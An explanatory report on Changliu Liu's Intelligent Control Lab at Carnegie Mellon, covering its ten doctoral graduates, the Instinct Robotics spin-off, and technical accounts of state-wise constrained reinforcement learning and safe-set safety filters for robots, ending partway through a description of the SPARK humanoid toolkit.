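# Changliu Liu's Students and the Influence of the Intelligent Control Lab's Safety Research

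## The lab, its graduates and where they went

Changliu Liu is an associate professor in the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where she leads the Intelligent Control Lab. The lab works on robots that share space with people: industrial arms, mobile robots, four-legged robots and, lately, humanoids. Much of its research is about physical safety, such as keeping a robot arm from striking the worker beside it or a humanoid from hitting a shelf or its own leg. Ideally, someone can show that the robot will avoid such collisions before anyone switches it on.

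Liu received her doctorate in engineering from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, spent 2018 as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and joined Carnegie Mellon in January 2019, according to the Intelligent Control Lab's *Professor Changliu Liu* page. She has taught a course on provably safe robotics since that autumn. She brought some research with her. The earliest items on the lab's *News* page, from 2019, include a survey of algorithms for verifying neural networks and a software toolbox called NeuralVerification.jl. A workshop at Stanford introduced the toolbox that June. Work of this kind predates the lab's graduates, so they should not be credited with its influence.

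### Terms and approaches

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In recent robots it is often a neural network that takes in joint angles, camera images or distances to obstacles and outputs motor commands. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A crash during training only reduces the reward, so a robot that learns this way usually makes mistakes before it learns to avoid them.

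A safety filter checks each action a robot plans and corrects it before the robot carries it out. In the university's announcement of an award to Liu, Lindahl (2025) called such additions to an existing system "safe guardians." Neural network verification means proving that a network's output stays within stated bounds for every input in a stated set, whereas testing can check only a sample of those inputs.

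The lab's safety research takes three approaches, which apply at different stages. One is to train a policy that respects a limit at every time step. This work includes the state-wise constrained policy optimization algorithm and the GUARD benchmark. Another is to correct the robot's actions while it moves, using controllers from the safe set algorithm family, which the SPARK toolkit packages for humanoids. The last is to prove properties of a neural network before it is used, and the lab wrote ModelVerification.jl to do this.

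According to the abstract of a paper on the website of Yifan Sun, a doctoral student in the lab, exploration during reinforcement learning usually leads to safety violations, while safe control needs a good prior model of how the robot moves, which is hard to get. Verification is difficult because, although a neural network is only a long chain of simple arithmetic, proving anything about the whole chain can be very hard.

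### The ten doctorates

Ten people had earned doctorates from the lab by late 2026. In the table, entries in quotation marks are titles of theses or thesis proposals; the others describe the graduate's research. A dash means no co-adviser was found.

| | Graduate | Defence | Thesis subject | Co-adviser | First known job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jaskaran Grover | 2023 | "System Identification and Control of Multiagent Systems Through Interactions" (proposal) | – | No public record found |
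| 2 | Weiye Zhao | September 2023 | "State-wise Safe Learning and Control" | – | Instinct Robotics, co-founder and chief executive |
| 3 | Tianhao Wei | 2024 | Safe control and neural network verification | – | Instinct Robotics, co-founder and chief operating officer |
| 4 | Abulikemu Abuduweili | August 2025 | Robot learning that keeps adapting | – | Apple, robotics researcher |
| 5 | Simin Liu | August 2025 | Safe control and motion planning | John Dolan | No public record found |
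| 6 | Ravi Pandya | 2025 | Safe interaction between robots and people | Andrea Bajcsy | Nuro, research scientist |
| 7 | Rui Chen | 2026 | Safe control of robot arms and humanoids | – | Instinct Robotics, co-founder and chief technology officer |
| 8 | Tairan He | April 2026 | "Scalable Sim-to-Real Learning for General-Purpose Humanoid Skills" | Guanya Shi | No public record found |
| 9 | Hanjiang Hu | 2026 | Verification and safety of learned controllers | – | No public record found |
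| 10 | Ruixuan Liu | 2026 | "Prompt-to-Product: Generative Assembly via Bimanual Manipulation" (proposal) | – | No public record found |

The lab announced Zhao's defence in *Weiye Passed Thesis Defense!* (2023), but the thesis is dated 2024, and there is no record of what Zhao did between the defence and the company's launch. Abuduweili says he defended his thesis and started at Apple in August 2025. The *People* page of the Intent Lab, Bajcsy's group at Carnegie Mellon, lists Pandya as a doctoral student there from 2023 to 2025 and then at Nuro, a self-driving company. Simin Liu was in Dolan's group from 2020 to 2025, and the DRIVE Lab's *People* page names Changliu Liu as her co-adviser. The Intelligent Control Lab shares at least three of its ten graduates, including Tairan He, with other groups at the university.

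Six of the ten worked mainly on safety: Zhao, Wei, Simin Liu, Pandya, Chen and Hu. Grover is a borderline case. His proposal applied system identification, which means estimating a model of something from its observed behaviour, to groups of interacting robots. That subject is not itself safety, but the lab published a paper in 2021 on identifying safe controllers this way. The theses of Abuduweili, Tairan He and Ruixuan Liu have other subjects, though all three also co-wrote safety papers.

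Abuduweili's problem was that a robot's model of itself goes stale. A walking robot's next state depends on its present state and its motor commands in a complicated, nonlinear way, and controllers that must plan through such a model in real time are slow. His way round this uses an idea called the Koopman operator. A neural network g turns the state x into a longer list of features, z = g(x), chosen so that the features evolve almost linearly:

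z(t+1) ≈ A z(t) + B u(t)

Here u is the motor command, and A and B are fixed matrices. Planning with a linear model is fast and well understood, but the model's accuracy depends on the features and degrades when the robot or the terrain changes. According to the Intelligent Control Lab's *Koopman Theory for Robot Learning and Control* page, the lab addresses this by repeatedly collecting data and adding features, with a proof that the error of the linear approximation converges monotonically. Simple linear controllers built on these models controlled two humanoids and three four-legged robots over varied terrain.

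This line of work returned to safety in a 2026 paper by Sebin Jung, Abuduweili and colleagues, who combined the learned linear model and the safe set algorithm in a single optimisation problem. The robot can then follow its task and avoid obstacles without a separate filter behind the controller. They tested the method on a robot arm and a four-legged robot. To move from simulation to hardware, they kept the neural network fixed and re-fitted only A and B, using a small amount of data from the real robot.

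Tairan He had started in safe reinforcement learning, writing several papers with Zhao, before he turned to humanoids. Tairan He's *Scalable Sim-to-Real Learning for General-Purpose Humanoid Skills* (2026) is about training in simulation and getting the result to work on a real robot. It builds on four systems:

- H2O lets a person steer a full-sized humanoid in real time by moving their own body.
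- OmniH2O extends this to dexterous work with the hands and to several kinds of control device.
- HOVER merges different modes of control into one policy.
- ASAP deals with the mismatch between simulator and hardware by learning a correction to the robot's actions, so that agile movements survive the transfer.

One chapter of Tairan He's thesis is about safety. It covers a system called ABS, and its main point is that a robot has to see its surroundings to move through them safely. The Robotics Institute's *RI PhD Thesis Defense* (2026) notice lists Shi and Liu as joint chairs of his committee. According to the *Tairan He* page on NVIDIA's site, he also belonged to a robotics research group at the chip company during his doctorate, but this doesn't show that he took a job there afterwards.

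Ruixuan Liu changed subject most visibly. The papers up to 2022 on the Intelligent Control Lab's *Liu, Ruixuan* page are nearly all about people and robots working side by side. One predicts how a worker's arm will move. Another adapts the safe set algorithm to industrial arms, whose acceleration can change only at a limited rate. A third, on handing objects to people, won a best student paper award. Bricks first appear in 2023, in work on robots learning assembly from a human demonstration, and within two years they were the subject of Ruixuan Liu's thesis.

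The Robotics Institute's notice for the May 2025 thesis proposal *Prompt-to-Product* describes a pipeline that turns a typed request into a finished Lego model. A generative model, BrickGPT (then called LegoGPT), designs the structure. A physics module estimates the stress at each connection between bricks and uses this to estimate whether the structure will stand. Two robot arms then assemble it from commercial bricks. The Intelligent Control Lab's *Unleashing Creativity with AI and Robots* page reports products of more than 100 parts, more than half an hour of continuous autonomous work and sub-millimetre precision.

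BrickGPT won the Marr Prize, the best paper award at the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision. Ava Pun is the first of the paper's six authors and Ruixuan Liu is the third. The award is not evidence of the safety research's influence, because "stable" in this paper means that a brick model does not fall over.

Yifan Sun, who co-wrote many of the safety papers, was still a doctoral student when the tenth graduate defended. He is first author of SPARK and shares first authorship of GUARD with Zhao. He took a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon in 2023 and began his doctorate in the lab in autumn 2024.

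### Instinct Robotics

Three of the graduates, Zhao, Wei and Chen, founded Instinct Robotics with their adviser, Liu, who is its chief scientist, according to the Pittsburgh Technology Council's *RIDC Signs New Tenant at Mill 19*. The article calls Chen a PhD graduate, though the lab dates his defence to 2026. The company makes robot systems for grinding, polishing and welding, and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners led its seed round of several million dollars. By August 2025, when its landlord, RIDC, published *Instinct Robotics leases space at Mill 19* (2025), the company had a small office there and was planning its first pilots with manufacturers.

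The company grew out of a job for Siemens Energy, where workers had to polish the inside of a gas turbine duct by hand, which took more than eight hours per duct. The ARM Institute, a manufacturing consortium with funding from the US defence department, sponsored a project to automate the work in 2019 and paid for a second round in 2022. The robot has to reach into the cramped, curved metal duct, find the weld bead and grind it off without hitting the walls. The lab reports that the system removed the beads with sub-millimetre precision.

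It is less clear whether the company uses the lab's safety methods. Liu told the ARM Institute, in *Five Questions with Instinct Robotics* (2025), that the founders wanted to bring "fast decision-making and safe execution" to manufacturing, and that the 2019 project had used the team's fast and safe planning and control algorithms on a Siemens Energy shop floor. This connects the company to the lab's research, but she named no particular algorithm. The Intelligent Control Lab's *From Project Funding to a Solved Problem & New Start-Up* lists five components of the polishing system: laser calibration, tool calibration, surface measurement, path generation and control of the contact pressure. None of them is a safety filter or a verified network. The company most likely inherited the lab's motion planning, which includes keeping the arm off the walls, but any use of the safe set algorithm or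 of state-wise training is unconfirmed.

In the same interview, Liu said that factories are slow to adopt AI partly because there is a lack of methods for certifying it. She suggested that manufacturers new to AI begin with valuable tasks that are not highly safety-critical.

### How to tell influence from citation

Even if every Instinct Robotics robot ran the safe set algorithm, that would be weak evidence of influence, because the method's own developers would be the ones adopting it. Uptake means use by others, and it has four grades. In the first and lowest, an outside paper cites the work as background. In the second, outside researchers use the method as a comparison, which requires them at least to run it or copy its reported results. In the third, they reuse the lab's definitions or code in their own work. In the fourth, a product or technical standard includes the method.

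A citation count includes all of this, along with citations from the lab's own papers. The Intelligent Control Lab's *Zhao, Weiye* page lists 26 papers besides the thesis, all co-authored by Liu. Many of them extend an earlier paper and therefore have to cite it, so a productive lab can raise its own citation count unintentionally.

Passing mentions also inflate the count. People cite papers like the lab's 2023 survey of state-wise safe reinforcement learning in an opening paragraph to show that the field exists, and such a citation isn't evidence that they used anything in the survey.

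Joint authorship makes it hard to tell whose influence a citation count measures. Zhao, Tairan He, Chen and Wei wrote that survey with Liu, so adding up the graduates' totals would count each citation of it four times. Shi co-advised the thesis that the humanoid papers belong to, so a large total for Tairan He would only partly reflect the influence of the Intelligent Control Lab, and very little of it would reflect the lab's work on safety.

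## Training policies that are safe at every step

Penalizing a robot for each collision does not guarantee that it will avoid collisions after training. If the reward for speed is large enough, the policy that earns the most reward may still crash occasionally. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed making safety a constraint separate from the reward, so that training searches for the most rewarding policy among those that stay within a limit.

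The case for training a policy to be safe, instead of adding a safety filter afterwards, is strongest for complicated robots. A filter needs either a good model of the robot, which is hard to get for a humanoid, or a learned estimate of danger, and a poor estimate lets unsafe actions through. A policy with the limit built in needs neither a model nor a separate filter. On one simple navigation task, Zhao and colleagues tried a method that passes every action through a learned safety layer. It ended with an average safety violation of 11.7 per episode, while ordinary reinforcement learning with no safety measure ended with 0.7. They blamed the layer's linear approximation, which is inaccurate for robots that move in highly nonlinear ways.

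### A budget or a limit

Most earlier work on safe reinforcement learning set a budget for a whole episode. Each step t has a cost c(t), which is zero when the robot is safe, and the expected total must stay below a budget d:

E[c(0) + γ c(1) + γ² c(2) + …] ≤ d

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. A state-wise constraint limits each step separately:

c(t) ≤ w for every t

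Limiting the cost of every step also limits the total over an episode, but a policy can stay within a total budget and still exceed the per-step limit. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a per-step limit of w = 0.01, the discounted total cannot exceed about 1. A budget of 1, however, also allows a single step with a cost of 1, a hundred times the limit. In many of the lab's tests, the cost is how far the robot has gone into a forbidden circle, so the budget could allow a robot to drive through the middle of a circle when the per-step limit would only let it clip the edge.

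The idea of training policies to be safe at every step is older than the lab's work on it. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) reviewed 18 methods dating back to 2017, four of them from the lab. They sorted the methods first by whether safety holds only after training has converged or during training as well. They then separated hierarchical agents, which pair a policy with a safety monitor that corrects it, from end-to-end agents, which consist of a single policy.

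Their main conclusion was that every guarantee depends on an assumption about how the robot moves, such as exact equations, a perfect simulator or a known limit on how abruptly the motion can change. Strong assumptions give firm guarantees but hold for few robots, and they named snake robots and humanoids as hard cases. Safety during training also lowers reward, because the robot explores less and a safety layer distorts the signal the policy learns from.

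Zhao and colleagues wrote that state-wise guarantees were still hard to obtain for end-to-end agents, even after convergence. They suggested starting from constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm by Joshua Achiam and others with a guarantee for total cost, and extending its mathematics to the cost of each step. State-wise constrained policy optimization (SCPO), which appeared four months later, does this.

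### How SCPO works

Constraining every step separately takes too much computation, because the amount grows almost as the cube of the episode's length. SCPO instead constrains only the highest cost in an episode, since if that is below w, all the others are too. This is difficult because reinforcement learning algorithms work with sums along an episode rather than maximums.

SCPO gets around this by keeping a running record M of the highest cost so far and adding it to the state. At each step it charges only the increase over the record, D = max(c − M, 0). Here is an episode with four steps:

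| Step | Cost | Record before the step | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The charges sum to 0.5, the worst cost, while the plain total is 0.8. The charge depends on what happened earlier, so the state has to include the record. Without it, the same position could have different charges and the algorithm could not predict them.

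Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an older technique from control theory, already limited the worst cost along a path by computing that maximum directly. According to *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the advantage of writing the maximum as a sum is that existing theory then gives bounds on the error.

SCPO needs such a bound because it must judge a new policy before running it, using only data from the old one. It makes a small change each time, within a "trust region" around the current policy π_k. The new policy π is the one with the highest estimated reward that satisfies two conditions:

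average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

J_D(π_k) + E[A_D] + 2(H+1) ε √(δ/2) ≤ w

KL divergence measures how much the two policies differ in the actions they choose, and δ is the largest difference allowed. J_D is the expected sum of charges, which equals the expected worst cost. The term E[A_D] estimates how much the new policy's choices would change J_D. This estimate uses the states the old policy visited, but the new policy will visit others, so the last term on the left adds a margin for error. The margin grows with the number of steps, H+1, and with ε, the largest average change in cost that the new policy's actions would cause from any one state.

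If each update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's expected worst cost is at most w, and its reward can fall only by a bounded amount. The guarantee requires no model of the robot. In practice, the algorithm estimates every term from samples and simplifies the equations, so sometimes no policy satisfies the conditions. When that happens, the algorithm takes a step that only reduces cost. In one test, the estimated bound fell below the true value early in training, but afterwards it stayed about 0.001 above the true value, which was then between 0.01 and 0.05.

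Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO in simulation, on an extended version of the Safety Gym benchmark. The robots had to reach a goal while avoiding circles on the ground, spheres in the air or fixed pillars. The 14 main tests used five robots: a point, a three-link swimmer, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a drone. The team compared SCPO with eight other algorithms, including CPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which has no safety constraint.

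SCPO had the lowest average cost per step over training in all 14 tests, and the lowest final cost per episode in 12. For the ant among eight hazards, its final cost was 0.033 per episode, compared with 0.096 for the best other method and 0.187 for TRPO, with almost the same reward. SCPO gave up more reward with the point robot among eight pillars, where its cost was 0.26 to TRPO's 3.48 and its reward was 2.42 to TRPO's 2.61. In the two drone tests where SCPO did not have the lowest final cost, the safety layer that had failed so badly on the ground did.

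These results are good, but they do not quite test the argument for state-wise limits. Every constrained algorithm ran with its limit set to zero. A total budget of zero is equivalent to a per-step limit of zero, because costs that are never negative can sum to zero only if each one is zero. The tests therefore show that SCPO gets closer to zero than its rivals, but not how it compares when some cost is acceptable. SCPO constrains the worst cost in an episode, but the authors plotted that quantity only for SCPO, in two tests, and did not report it in the comparison with rivals.

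### Average and worst case

The main objection to SCPO is that it limits only the average of each episode's worst cost. If 99 episodes out of 100 have a worst cost of 0 and one has a worst cost of 1, the expected worst cost is 0.01, so a limit of 0.05 would accept the policy despite the bad episode. An expected worst cost of zero would rule out bad episodes, but none of the policies in the tests reached it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that violations remain possible in use and strongly recommended adding an explicit safety monitor in safety-critical applications, which considerably weakens the case for doing without one.

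Their next answer was absolute state-wise constrained policy optimization (ASCPO), which also counts how much the worst cost varies between episodes:

mean + k × variance ≤ w

In the example the variance is 0.0099. With k = 10 the left side is about 0.11, and the policy fails the limit of 0.05. The variance has two sources, chance events after the same start and differences between starting positions, and ASCPO bounds each separately. Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst cost then stays below w with a probability of at least

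p = 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1)

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy can have. Earlier methods with high-probability guarantees needed some knowledge of how the robot moves, and ASCPO does not.

The weak point is ψ, because a policy that is safe every time has almost no variance, and the guaranteed probability approaches zero as ψ does. In the example, even if ψ were as large as 0.0099, k = 10 would guarantee only about 50%. Raising k to 100 brings the guarantee to 99%, but then the left side is 1.0, so the limit would have to be as high as the cost of the bad episode. Penalising variance should still steer training away from policies with rare disasters, but the promise of "high probability" needs care.

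The theorem also applies to an idealised algorithm. The working version replaces some maxima over all states with averages and treats other terms as tunable settings, because this improved training. In the reported simulated locomotion experiments, this version handled state-wise constraints significantly better than existing methods.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) had applied the same idea to reward a year earlier in *Absolute Policy Optimization*. They maximised the mean reward minus k times its variance, which raises a floor that most episodes should stay above, and proved that with exact updates this floor never falls from one policy to the next. Their algorithm, APO, had the highest final average reward in 29 of 62 Atari games, against 17 for PPO, a widely used successor to TRPO. When the algorithms were compared on their worst rewards at the end of training, APO came first in 27 games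 and PPO in 20. On 12 robot tasks, APO came first in nine on each measure.

APO is a method for consistent performance and does not guarantee safety. A lower bound on the reward keeps a robot out of danger only if the reward accounts for every danger, and constrained training was meant to avoid that assumption.

### Safety while the policy is still learning

Neither SCPO nor ASCPO prevents crashes early in training. These crashes are tolerable in a simulator but expensive on a real robot. A safety filter would prevent them, but a policy trained with a filter is never exposed to the consequences of its mistakes and may be unsafe once the filter is removed.

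Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, tried to get both kinds of safety with an algorithm called S-3PO. During training, a filter called the implicit safe set algorithm replaces each unsafe action a with a safe one, a*. The algorithm then compares the danger each would have led to:

imaginary cost = φ(state after a) − φ(state after a*)

The safety index φ is zero or below in safe states. SCPO then trains the policy to keep the highest imaginary cost at zero. If the policy does this in every episode, the filter never acts and can be removed without changing the policy's behavior.

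The proof assumes that the robot's motion is deterministic and that a perfect simulator is available during training. The filter's own guarantee covers a vehicle avoiding obstacles on a flat surface. It assumes that time steps are close to zero, that at most one obstacle poses a threat at any moment, and that the vehicle can always produce the acceleration and turning it needs.

Sun and colleagues report zero violations in training. Their detailed results are more mixed. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training:

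| Robot and obstacles | TRPO | SCPO | S-3PO with filter | S-3PO without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 0.5078 | 0.0326 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.2619 | 0.0523 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.5208 | 0.0703 | 0.0000 | 0.1710 |
| Point, 1 pillar | 0.2414 | 0.0040 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Point, 4 pillars | 0.4112 | 0.0064 | 0.0000 | 0.0114 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 3.1552 | 0.2589 | 0.0000 | 0.0147 |
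| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.3840 | 0.3919 | 0.0001 | 0.0313 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.3559 | 0.2384 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.2395 | 0.1423 | 0.2665 | 0.3437 |

The results for the point robot support the claim well. The two-legged walker is a clear exception. Even with the filter, its final cost was higher than with TRPO, which ignores safety. The filter is probably the cause, since a walking robot cannot accelerate in every direction on demand. With the same filter added to plain TRPO, the ant's training cost was 0.35, about the same as without the filter.

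Policies trained with S-3PO learned to rely less on the filter. With one hazard, the filter intervened on about 3% of the point robot's steps, compared with 27% under filtered TRPO.

All the figures in the table are uncertain. SCPO's cost for the swimmer with one hazard is 0.39 here, slightly worse than TRPO's, but it was 0.07 in SCPO's own paper on what appears to be the same test. Both papers averaged only two training runs per figure, so small differences between algorithms mean little.

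### GUARD and use outside the lab

The robot tasks for APO and S-3PO come from GUARD, the lab's benchmark. *GUARD* (2023) combines customisable tasks with ready-made implementations of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, so researchers can compare methods under the same conditions. The APO experiments used seven of its robots, including a robot arm, a one-legged hopper and a drone. The robots had to reach goals, push a ball to a target or chase moving objects. The S-3PO experiments added hazards and pillars.

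GUARD's developers set baselines for later work by running the algorithms on its tasks and scoring their reward, total cost and cost rate relative to TRPO. They planned to add more realistic robots, tasks that involve speed control or physical contact, and algorithms that can reuse data from earlier policies.

Five months after GUARD appeared, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a team mainly at Peking University, released a competitor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, which they also presented as a unified benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Use of GUARD outside the lab is unconfirmed, so it would be premature to call it a standard test.

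The code for SCPO, APO and ASCPO is also public, so other groups can run it. ASCPO and S-3PO build on SCPO, but they are the lab's own papers, so they don't show influence outside it. The phrase "state-wise safety" is poor evidence of influence too. Many of the methods in the 2023 survey came from other groups and predate SCPO, so an outside paper on the subject may not draw on the lab's work. An outside paper that used SCPO's running record of the highest cost would be much stronger evidence, because SCPO introduced that construction.

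## Correcting a robot's actions while it moves

A safety filter can check each command before it reaches the motors, whether the command comes from a trained policy, a hand-written program or a person steering the robot by remote control. Training can't make that person's movements safe, but the filter can still check them. Because the filter's guarantee doesn't depend on where the commands come from, engineers can replace the policy without redoing the safety work. However, the filter needs some kind of model of the robot.

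The lab's filters are based on the safe set algorithm, which Liu published with Masayoshi Tomizuka at Berkeley in 2014, about five years before the lab existed. Her students mostly worked on extending it to robots with limited strength, uncertain models and many moving parts.

### The safe set algorithm

The algorithm judges each state by its safety index φ. To keep a robot at least d_min away from an obstacle, a common choice is

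φ = d_min² − d² − k × (rate of change of d)

where d is the current distance. Distance alone isn't enough, because a fast robot two metres from a wall may already be unable to stop. The last term raises φ when the robot is closing in, and k sets how much speed counts.

While φ is below zero, the filter passes on the planned action u₀ unchanged. When φ is zero or above, φ must fall at rate η or faster, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

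minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dφ/dt ≤ −η

The corrected action is the permitted action nearest to the planned one. In many robot models, the command enters the equations linearly, so the permitted actions lie on one side of a flat boundary and standard software finds the nearest one quickly.

If a permitted action always exists, a robot that starts safe stays safe. Liu and Tomizuka showed that one always exists when the motors can produce unlimited force. Much of the students' theory is about ensuring that one also exists with real motors, whose force is limited.

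### Comparison with control barrier functions

The best-known alternative, the control barrier function, also dates from 2014, when Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada applied it to cruise control. In the same notation, its rule is dφ/dt ≤ −λφ at all times. With λ = 1, φ may rise by up to 10 per second when φ = −10, but this limit falls to zero as φ approaches zero. A barrier function therefore tends to intervene earlier and more gently than the safe set algorithm.

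In *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, Wei and Liu (2019) compared the two methods with two older ones that push the robot away from danger without solving an optimisation problem. They ran 40 simulated scenarios of 30 seconds each, in which a robot and a simulated human pursued separate goals. The table shows the highest goal-reaching score each method achieved without a collision. A dash means the method could not avoid collisions.

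| Method | Ball | Unicycle | Two-joint arm | Four-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set algorithm | 5.17 | 2.37 | – | 4.53 |
| Control barrier function | 6.07 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| Sliding mode | 5.37 | 3.23 | 0.39 | 5.83 |
| Potential field | 2.50 | – | 0.03 | 4.10 |
| Sublevel safe set (new) | 7.23 | 3.13 | 0.96 | 5.23 |

Barrier functions did better than the safe set algorithm on three of the four robots, and much worse on the four-joint arm. Wei and Liu's own combination, the sublevel safe set algorithm, acts only once φ reaches zero, and then requires φ to fall in proportion to its value. It came first or second on every robot, but to their surprise, the much cruder sliding mode method beat it twice. The comparison assumed that the robots' commands had no limits.

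### Choosing an index the robot can obey

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall. It approaches at a speed v of up to 3.5 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s², and η is 1. The index is φ = 1 − d² + kv, and braking at b changes it at the rate 2dv − kb. The filter therefore needs

b ≥ (2dv + 1) / k

At full speed, this gives:

| k | Distance (m) | φ | Braking required (m/s²) | Possible? |
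|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 15 | No |
| 4 | 2.00 | 11 | 3.75 | Yes |
| 4 | 3.87 | just above 0 | 7.02 | No |
| 8 | 5.38 | just above 0 | 4.83 | Yes |

Setting k = 4 passes a check at 2 metres but fails at full speed, because φ then reaches zero much farther out and the required braking grows with distance. With k = 8, the hardest case is full speed at about 5.38 metres, and the robot can brake hard enough even there, so a permitted action always exists.

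The filter fails at k = 1 and k = 4 for different reasons. With k = 1, φ reaches zero at 2.12 metres, and even full braking from there stops the robot 0.9 metres from the wall, closer than the limit allows. With k = 4, the robot has plenty of room, since it can stop in about 1.2 metres, but it can't lower φ as fast as the rule requires, so the proof no longer applies. With k = 8, the filter is overly cautious and intervenes at about 5.4 metres, although the robot could safely wait until 2.2.

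Finding parameters like k is called safety index synthesis. A few lines of algebra are enough here, but a six-joint arm has too many combinations of position and speed to check by hand.

### What the students added

In *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2022) look for a proof that no bad state exists, because checking a large sample of states might miss one. They write the conditions a bad state would have to meet as polynomial equations and inequalities, treating sines and cosines as extra variables. A solver then tries to combine these conditions into a contradiction, using the fact that a sum of squares is never negative. If it succeeds, no bad state exists.

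They tested the method on simulated planar robot arms with 2 to 14 joints. Every index it found passed 1,000 trial runs in which the robot kept choosing the most dangerous action. The search succeeded in 99.5% of attempts with two joints, 91.6% with ten and only 34.7% with fourteen. Since each index took less than half a second to compute, repeating a failed search takes little time. The more serious limitation is that the method needs the robot's exact equations of motion.

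In the wall example the braking limit is fixed, but on many robots it depends on the robot's state. Rui Chen, Zhao and Liu extended synthesis to this case in *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* (2023), and a simulated unicycle completed its runs with no violations. Synthesizing a single index could take more than ten minutes.

That is too slow if the robot changes while it is working, for example when a drone picks up a heavy package. In the wall example, if a wet floor cut braking to 4 m/s², k would have to rise from 8 to about 11.5. In *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) started from the old index and adjusted its parameters in small steps until the conditions of the proof held again. They weakened the joints of a simulated two-joint arm and sampled 1,000 states. The adapted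 index had a permitted action in all of them, while the old one failed more often as the joints became weaker. Until the update finishes, the robot still relies on the outdated index. Chen and colleagues suggested that a robot that can't update in time should stop and wait.

Some robots have no usable equations of motion, only a neural network trained to predict how they move. In *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wei and Liu (2021) turned the network into a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron that could be on or off, and used a solver to find the best safe action. They chose the index by evolutionary search, keeping the parameters that left the fewest sampled states without a permitted action. With this index, the robot succeeded in all 100 simulated collision-avoidance tasks. With a hand-tuned index, it never collided but was left without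 a permitted action in 11 of the tasks.

These tests took place inside the learned network, so its predictions were perfect by construction. Wei and Liu acknowledged that violations remain possible if the network differs from the real robot. The method was also slow, taking 0.36 seconds per action even with the smallest network. The follow-up, *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (2024), introduced an index that accounts for the worst case within an approximation of the network.

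Liu, Chen and Liu (2022) moved to hardware in *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm*, using a six-joint FANUC arm working next to a person. The arm requires a command every 8 milliseconds and limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Because this limit prevents the arm from braking hard immediately, the team added the acceleration of d to the index. In their experiments, the arm kept a safe distance from the person while doing its task. They checked by sampling that a permitted action exists, but did not prove it. They also assumed that the person moves at a constant velocity and considered only the closest pair of points between the arm and its surroundings.

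### A filter that needs only a simulator

The implicit safe set algorithm, first presented in 2021, only needs a way to predict where the robot will be next if it takes a given action. It doesn't require equations or access to the inside of a network. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the full version, which appeared in a journal in 2025.

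When a planned action is unsafe, the algorithm tries other actions in several random directions from it, doubling the step until it reaches a safe one. It then repeatedly halves the gap between the last unsafe action and the first safe one to find the boundary. It picks the boundary point closest to the original plan. If every direction fails, it searches a grid that gets finer until it finds a safe action. Zhao and colleagues proved that this search always succeeds if a region of safe actions exists, and derived a rule for choosing the index so that such a region exists.

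The 2021 proof treated time as continuous, but real controllers act at intervals. In a small demonstration, a filter designed for continuous time let φ jump well above zero between two steps. The journal version extends the proof to longer time steps but still assumes flat ground and at most one threatening obstacle at a time.

In eight Safety Gym tests, a policy trained with the filter had no violations. Constrained policy optimization, with its violation limit also set to zero, still had 23% to 105% as many violations as unconstrained training. The filtered policy earned on average 95% of the reward of three other safe learning methods, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. It lost the most reward when the robot had to push a box among four hazards, earning 73% of the reward from unconstrained training.

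The lack of violations is limited evidence of safety because the filter tested actions in the same simulator that then moved the robot. It could try an action, get the exact result and rewind. The tests show that the search works when predictions are perfect, but not how safe the robot would be if they were slightly wrong.

### Wrong models and conflicting limits

Each of these guarantees holds only if the error in the model is small enough. In the wall example, k = 8 leaves a margin of only about 3% at the hardest point, so the proof no longer applies to a robot whose brakes are 5% weaker than the model assumes. Designers can build in a larger margin, as the lab's published robust versions of the safe set algorithm do, but they then have to know how large the error could be, and the robot becomes more cautious.

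Enforcing several limits at once is harder because indices that work separately can conflict. If a cart is following the robot towards the wall, the index for the wall may require hard braking while the index for the cart forbids it. No action then satisfies both, and changing k for the wall alone cannot fix that. The proof for the implicit safe set algorithm assumes that such cases do not occur.

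Safety constraints routinely conflict on humanoids, because each arm has to avoid the other arm, the torso, the furniture and any people nearby. Chen, Sun and Liu's projected safe set algorithm (2025) handles these conflicts by relaxing the constraints as little as possible, so that the robot always has a command to carry out. This is a sensible way to choose the least bad action, but it no longer guarantees that every constraint holds.

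Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, offered a toolkit that people can add to an existing humanoid as a fail-safe. It packages the same five methods that Wei and Liu had compared in 2019 and lets users swap the robot, the task or the algorithm separately. The developers tried it on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 joints, using an Apple headset to track people's hands:

- The robot held a pose, moved away when a hand came too close and then returned.
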